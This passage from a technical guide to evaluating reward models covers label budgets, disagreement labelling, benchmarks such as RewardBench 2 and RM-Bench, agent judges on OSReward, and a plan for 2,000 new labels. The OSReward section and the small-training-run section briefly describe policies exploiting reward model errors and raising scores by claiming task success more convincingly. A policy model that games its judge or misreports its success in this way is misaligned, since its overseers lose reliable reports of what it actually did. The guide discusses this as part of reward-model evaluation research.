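Wen and colleagues found that, if the total number of answers in a test set is fixed, it is generally better to have more answers per prompt than more prompts. When they used five answers per prompt instead of the usual two and measured accuracy over all pairs, the correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results rose from 0.635 to 0.656, and the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.642 to 0.671. Other ways of comparing the reward model's ranking of the five answers with the reference ranking did slightly better. The advantage of having more answers per prompt shrank as the test set grew.

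Part of the advantage of having more answers per prompt comes from fixing the number of answers instead of the number of labels. A thousand answers make 500 pairs if each prompt has two, but 2,000 pairs if each has five. Ranking five answers can take seven comparisons, so 200 such prompts can need 1,400 comparisons, against 500 for the two-answer design. In a test with a fixed number of comparisons and simulated raters who sometimes made mistakes, extra answers still helped to predict best-of-n results, but the benefit soon ran out. They did not clearly help to predict PPO results.

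A developer who pays per comparison and plans to use PPO therefore has little reason to rank many answers per prompt. Spreading the labels over more prompts also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy.

### Labelling only the disagreements

To choose between two reward models, a developer needs labels only on the pairs that they order differently. If they disagree on a share D of pairs, and model A is right on a share q of those disagreements, then

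accuracy of A − accuracy of B = D × (2q − 1)

The developer can measure D, the share of pairs on which the two models disagree, without labels, because both models can score any number of pairs. If D is 20%, labelling 300 randomly chosen disagreements is enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within 2.3 points. The same precision would take 1,500 labels if the pairs were drawn at random from the full set.

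Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, go further and label only the most extreme disagreements. They had ten reward models score answers to 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they selected the ten comparisons on which the two models' rescaled score differences were furthest apart. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged these 450 comparisons. The highest-ranked reward model, built on Gemma 2 27B, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the comparisons from its pairs. The lowest-ranked, Skywork's V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed on 24.9%.

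Those percentages don't estimate accuracy on ordinary pairs. The selection rule may also favour reward models whose rescaled scores are widely spread. If model A's score differences are often large and model B's are always small, the extreme cases will be those where A's differences are largest, and a model's choices are more often right when its score differences are large. Sampling disagreements at random avoids this problem, and using human raters would avoid depending on one language model's judgments.

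### Benchmarks built to be hard

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers. The way the team decided which answers were right depended on the subject:

| Part | Prompts | How the team identified right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
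| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check of several right answers |

Each prompt outside the ties part has one right answer among four, which partly explains why leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The paper's highest score is 84.1%, from the same Skywork V2 model that came last in Luo and colleagues' contest. The overall score is a plain average of the six parts, so precise instructions and ties make up a third of the score but only 14% of the prompts. For the leading model, the margin is about 2.1 points.

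RM-Bench (2024) tests whether style affects a reward model's scores at the expense of content. Each correct answer and each subtly wrong one appears in a short version, a longer plain version and a longer formatted version. Comparing the scores of a plain correct answer and a formatted wrong one shows how much appearance can outweigh correctness. Such a test can isolate a known bias much better than ordinary held-out pairs, in which longer answers may also be more accurate. It can't detect biases that its designers didn't think to include.

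When a reward model writes out its reasons, a test can check those as well as its choices, as Lai and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. They found that training a reward model only to choose correctly can make its reasons worse. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with poor reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

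Gemini had the highest combined score for choice and reason on HelpSteer3, 73.7%, but it also wrote the references. The best model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 69.9%. The check may also reject a sound reason that the reference omits.

### Judging agents

Comparing pairs of chat answers is a poor test for a reward model that will judge an agent's work on a computer. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of agents doing tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Each recording contains screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, and the reward model has to decide whether the agent completed the task. Three people independently labelled each recording, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes per recording.

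The best of 27 models, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the recordings correctly. On a subset of 284 hard recordings, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, its accuracy was 69.7%. About 70% of the hard recordings are failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have done about as well. The team therefore also reports accuracy on successes and failures separately.

Across all the judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. The judges relied heavily on the agent's text. Removing its written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges saw made almost no difference. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by claiming success more convincingly.

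### Public tests become targets

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) discusses reward models in light of Goodhart's law. The law also applies to benchmarks, since any popular one can become a target. Even without copying test questions, developers train on similar data and publish the variants that score well. The original RewardBench may have reached this stage by 2024. RewardBench 2 delayed the problem by using previously unpublished prompts, but these became public when the benchmark was released.

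Gehrmann also questions general benchmarks because a reward model often encodes one organisation's rules, such as which requests to refuse. A low score may only mean that the benchmark's designers had different rules. Reward models are easier to compare on narrow, well-defined qualities, but a benchmark for these needs strong baselines. For example, on difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters chose the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

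Private test sets also become less reliable with repeated use, though more slowly than public ones. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good reward models on the same private set of 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the models' errors were independent, that score would be about 2.7 points too high on average. Real reward models share many errors, so the excess would be smaller, but the team should still confirm the result on pairs it hasn't used for choosing. A public benchmark remains useful for spotting a subject the model handles poorly or a broken training run, but teams shouldn't use it to choose between the final candidates.

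### Training a policy on a small scale

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend evaluations close to the intended use. The closest is a short training run in which the developer trains a copy of the policy against each candidate reward model, saves versions along the way, and asks people to compare the saved versions' answers with the starting policy's.

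Only this design tests the whole process from reward scores to policy behaviour, including whether the policy learns slowly or exploits the reward model's errors. It is also the most expensive. Frick and colleagues limited their human test to nine reward models because of cost, and each model in the comparison received about 2,000 votes. Even for a single comparison, a developer needs about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one policy wins 55% of the time.

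Testing the reward model with a smaller policy saves money, and Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes began to overoptimise at nearly the same distance from their starting points. But the best reward model can differ between policies, so the small policy should come from the same family as the real one. A run that ends early can also miss a later collapse.

### The designs compared

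| Design | Shift tested | Claim it can support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by rater | New people from the same recruitment | Accuracy carries over to people who labelled no training data | Retraining |
| Split by prompt group or date | New subjects, or later data | Accuracy carries over to those subjects or that period | Retraining |
| Split by answer-writing model | Unfamiliar writers | Accuracy doesn't depend on knowing a writer's style | Retraining and many unused pairs |
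| Several labels per pair | None | Predicted probabilities match how people divide | Five or more labels per pair |
| Fresh labels on the policy's answers | Current answers | The reward model ranks what the policy writes now | New labels each round |
| Two-halves test | Optimisation | Gains up to some point aren't peculiar to one half of the data | Two reward models and a policy run |
| Best-of-k curve | Mild optimisation | Selection finds correct answers up to k samples | Sampling and automatic checks |
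| Labels on disagreements | None | One reward model is more accurate than another | A few hundred labels |
| Constructed benchmark | Chosen difficulties | The reward model handles those difficulties | Minutes to run, but much work to build |
| Small training run | Optimisation of a real policy | The reward model improves this policy with this method | Policy training and hundreds of votes |

### A plan for 2,000 labels

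Suppose a team has 30,000 old comparisons, four candidate reward models and a policy it wants to train with reinforcement learning. It can pay for 2,000 new labels, each one person's choice between two answers. It should begin with the tests that need no new labels. Splits by rater and by prompt group show whether the training recipe depends on familiar people or subjects, and best-of-32 curves on maths and code show whether any candidate fails under mild selection. The team then collects the new labels from raters who labelled none of the old data, with a new prompt for every pair, and allocates them as follows.

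| Purpose | Labels | Pairs to label | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure rater agreement | 400 | 80 random pairs from the policy, five raters each | 5 points |
| Test all four candidates | 500 | 500 random pairs from the policy | 4 points at 70% accuracy |
| Compare the best two | 300 | Random pairs that they order differently | 2.3 points, if they disagree on 20% |
| Compare two trained policies | 500 | One answer from each policy | 4.4 points on the win rate |
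| Check for real improvement | 300 | The better policy against the starting policy | 5.7 points on the win rate |

The team uses the first 400 labels to estimate how high accuracy could go on its policy's answers. If raters agree only 60% of the time, a candidate with 62% accuracy may be doing well, and rejecting it would be a mistake. The team uses the next 500 labels to remove candidates that do clearly worse than the others on current answers. Because all four candidates score the same pairs, the team can measure the differences between them more precisely than the 4-point margin suggests.

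If the two finalists order fewer than 5% of pairs differently, their accuracies differ by less than 5 points. The team can then skip the third step and use its 300 labels to compare trained policies. If the finalists instead disagree on 20% of pairs and one is right on 60% of those, that one is about 4 points more accurate. The other may still train the better policy, so this lead doesn't settle the choice.

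For the last two steps, the team trains one small policy against each finalist and decides in advance which saved version of each policy to test, because choosing after seeing the votes would favour a version that did well by luck. Raters should have time and sources to check factual answers. The final 300 labels help detect whether both policies got worse, with one getting worse by less.

The weak point of the plan is the comparison between the two policies. If one policy would win 55% of votes in the long run, 500 votes give a clear result only about 61% of the time. Moving the 400 labels from the first step and the 300 from the third to this comparison would raise that to about 93%, but the team would not learn how often its raters agree or which finalist judges the policy's ordinary answers better.
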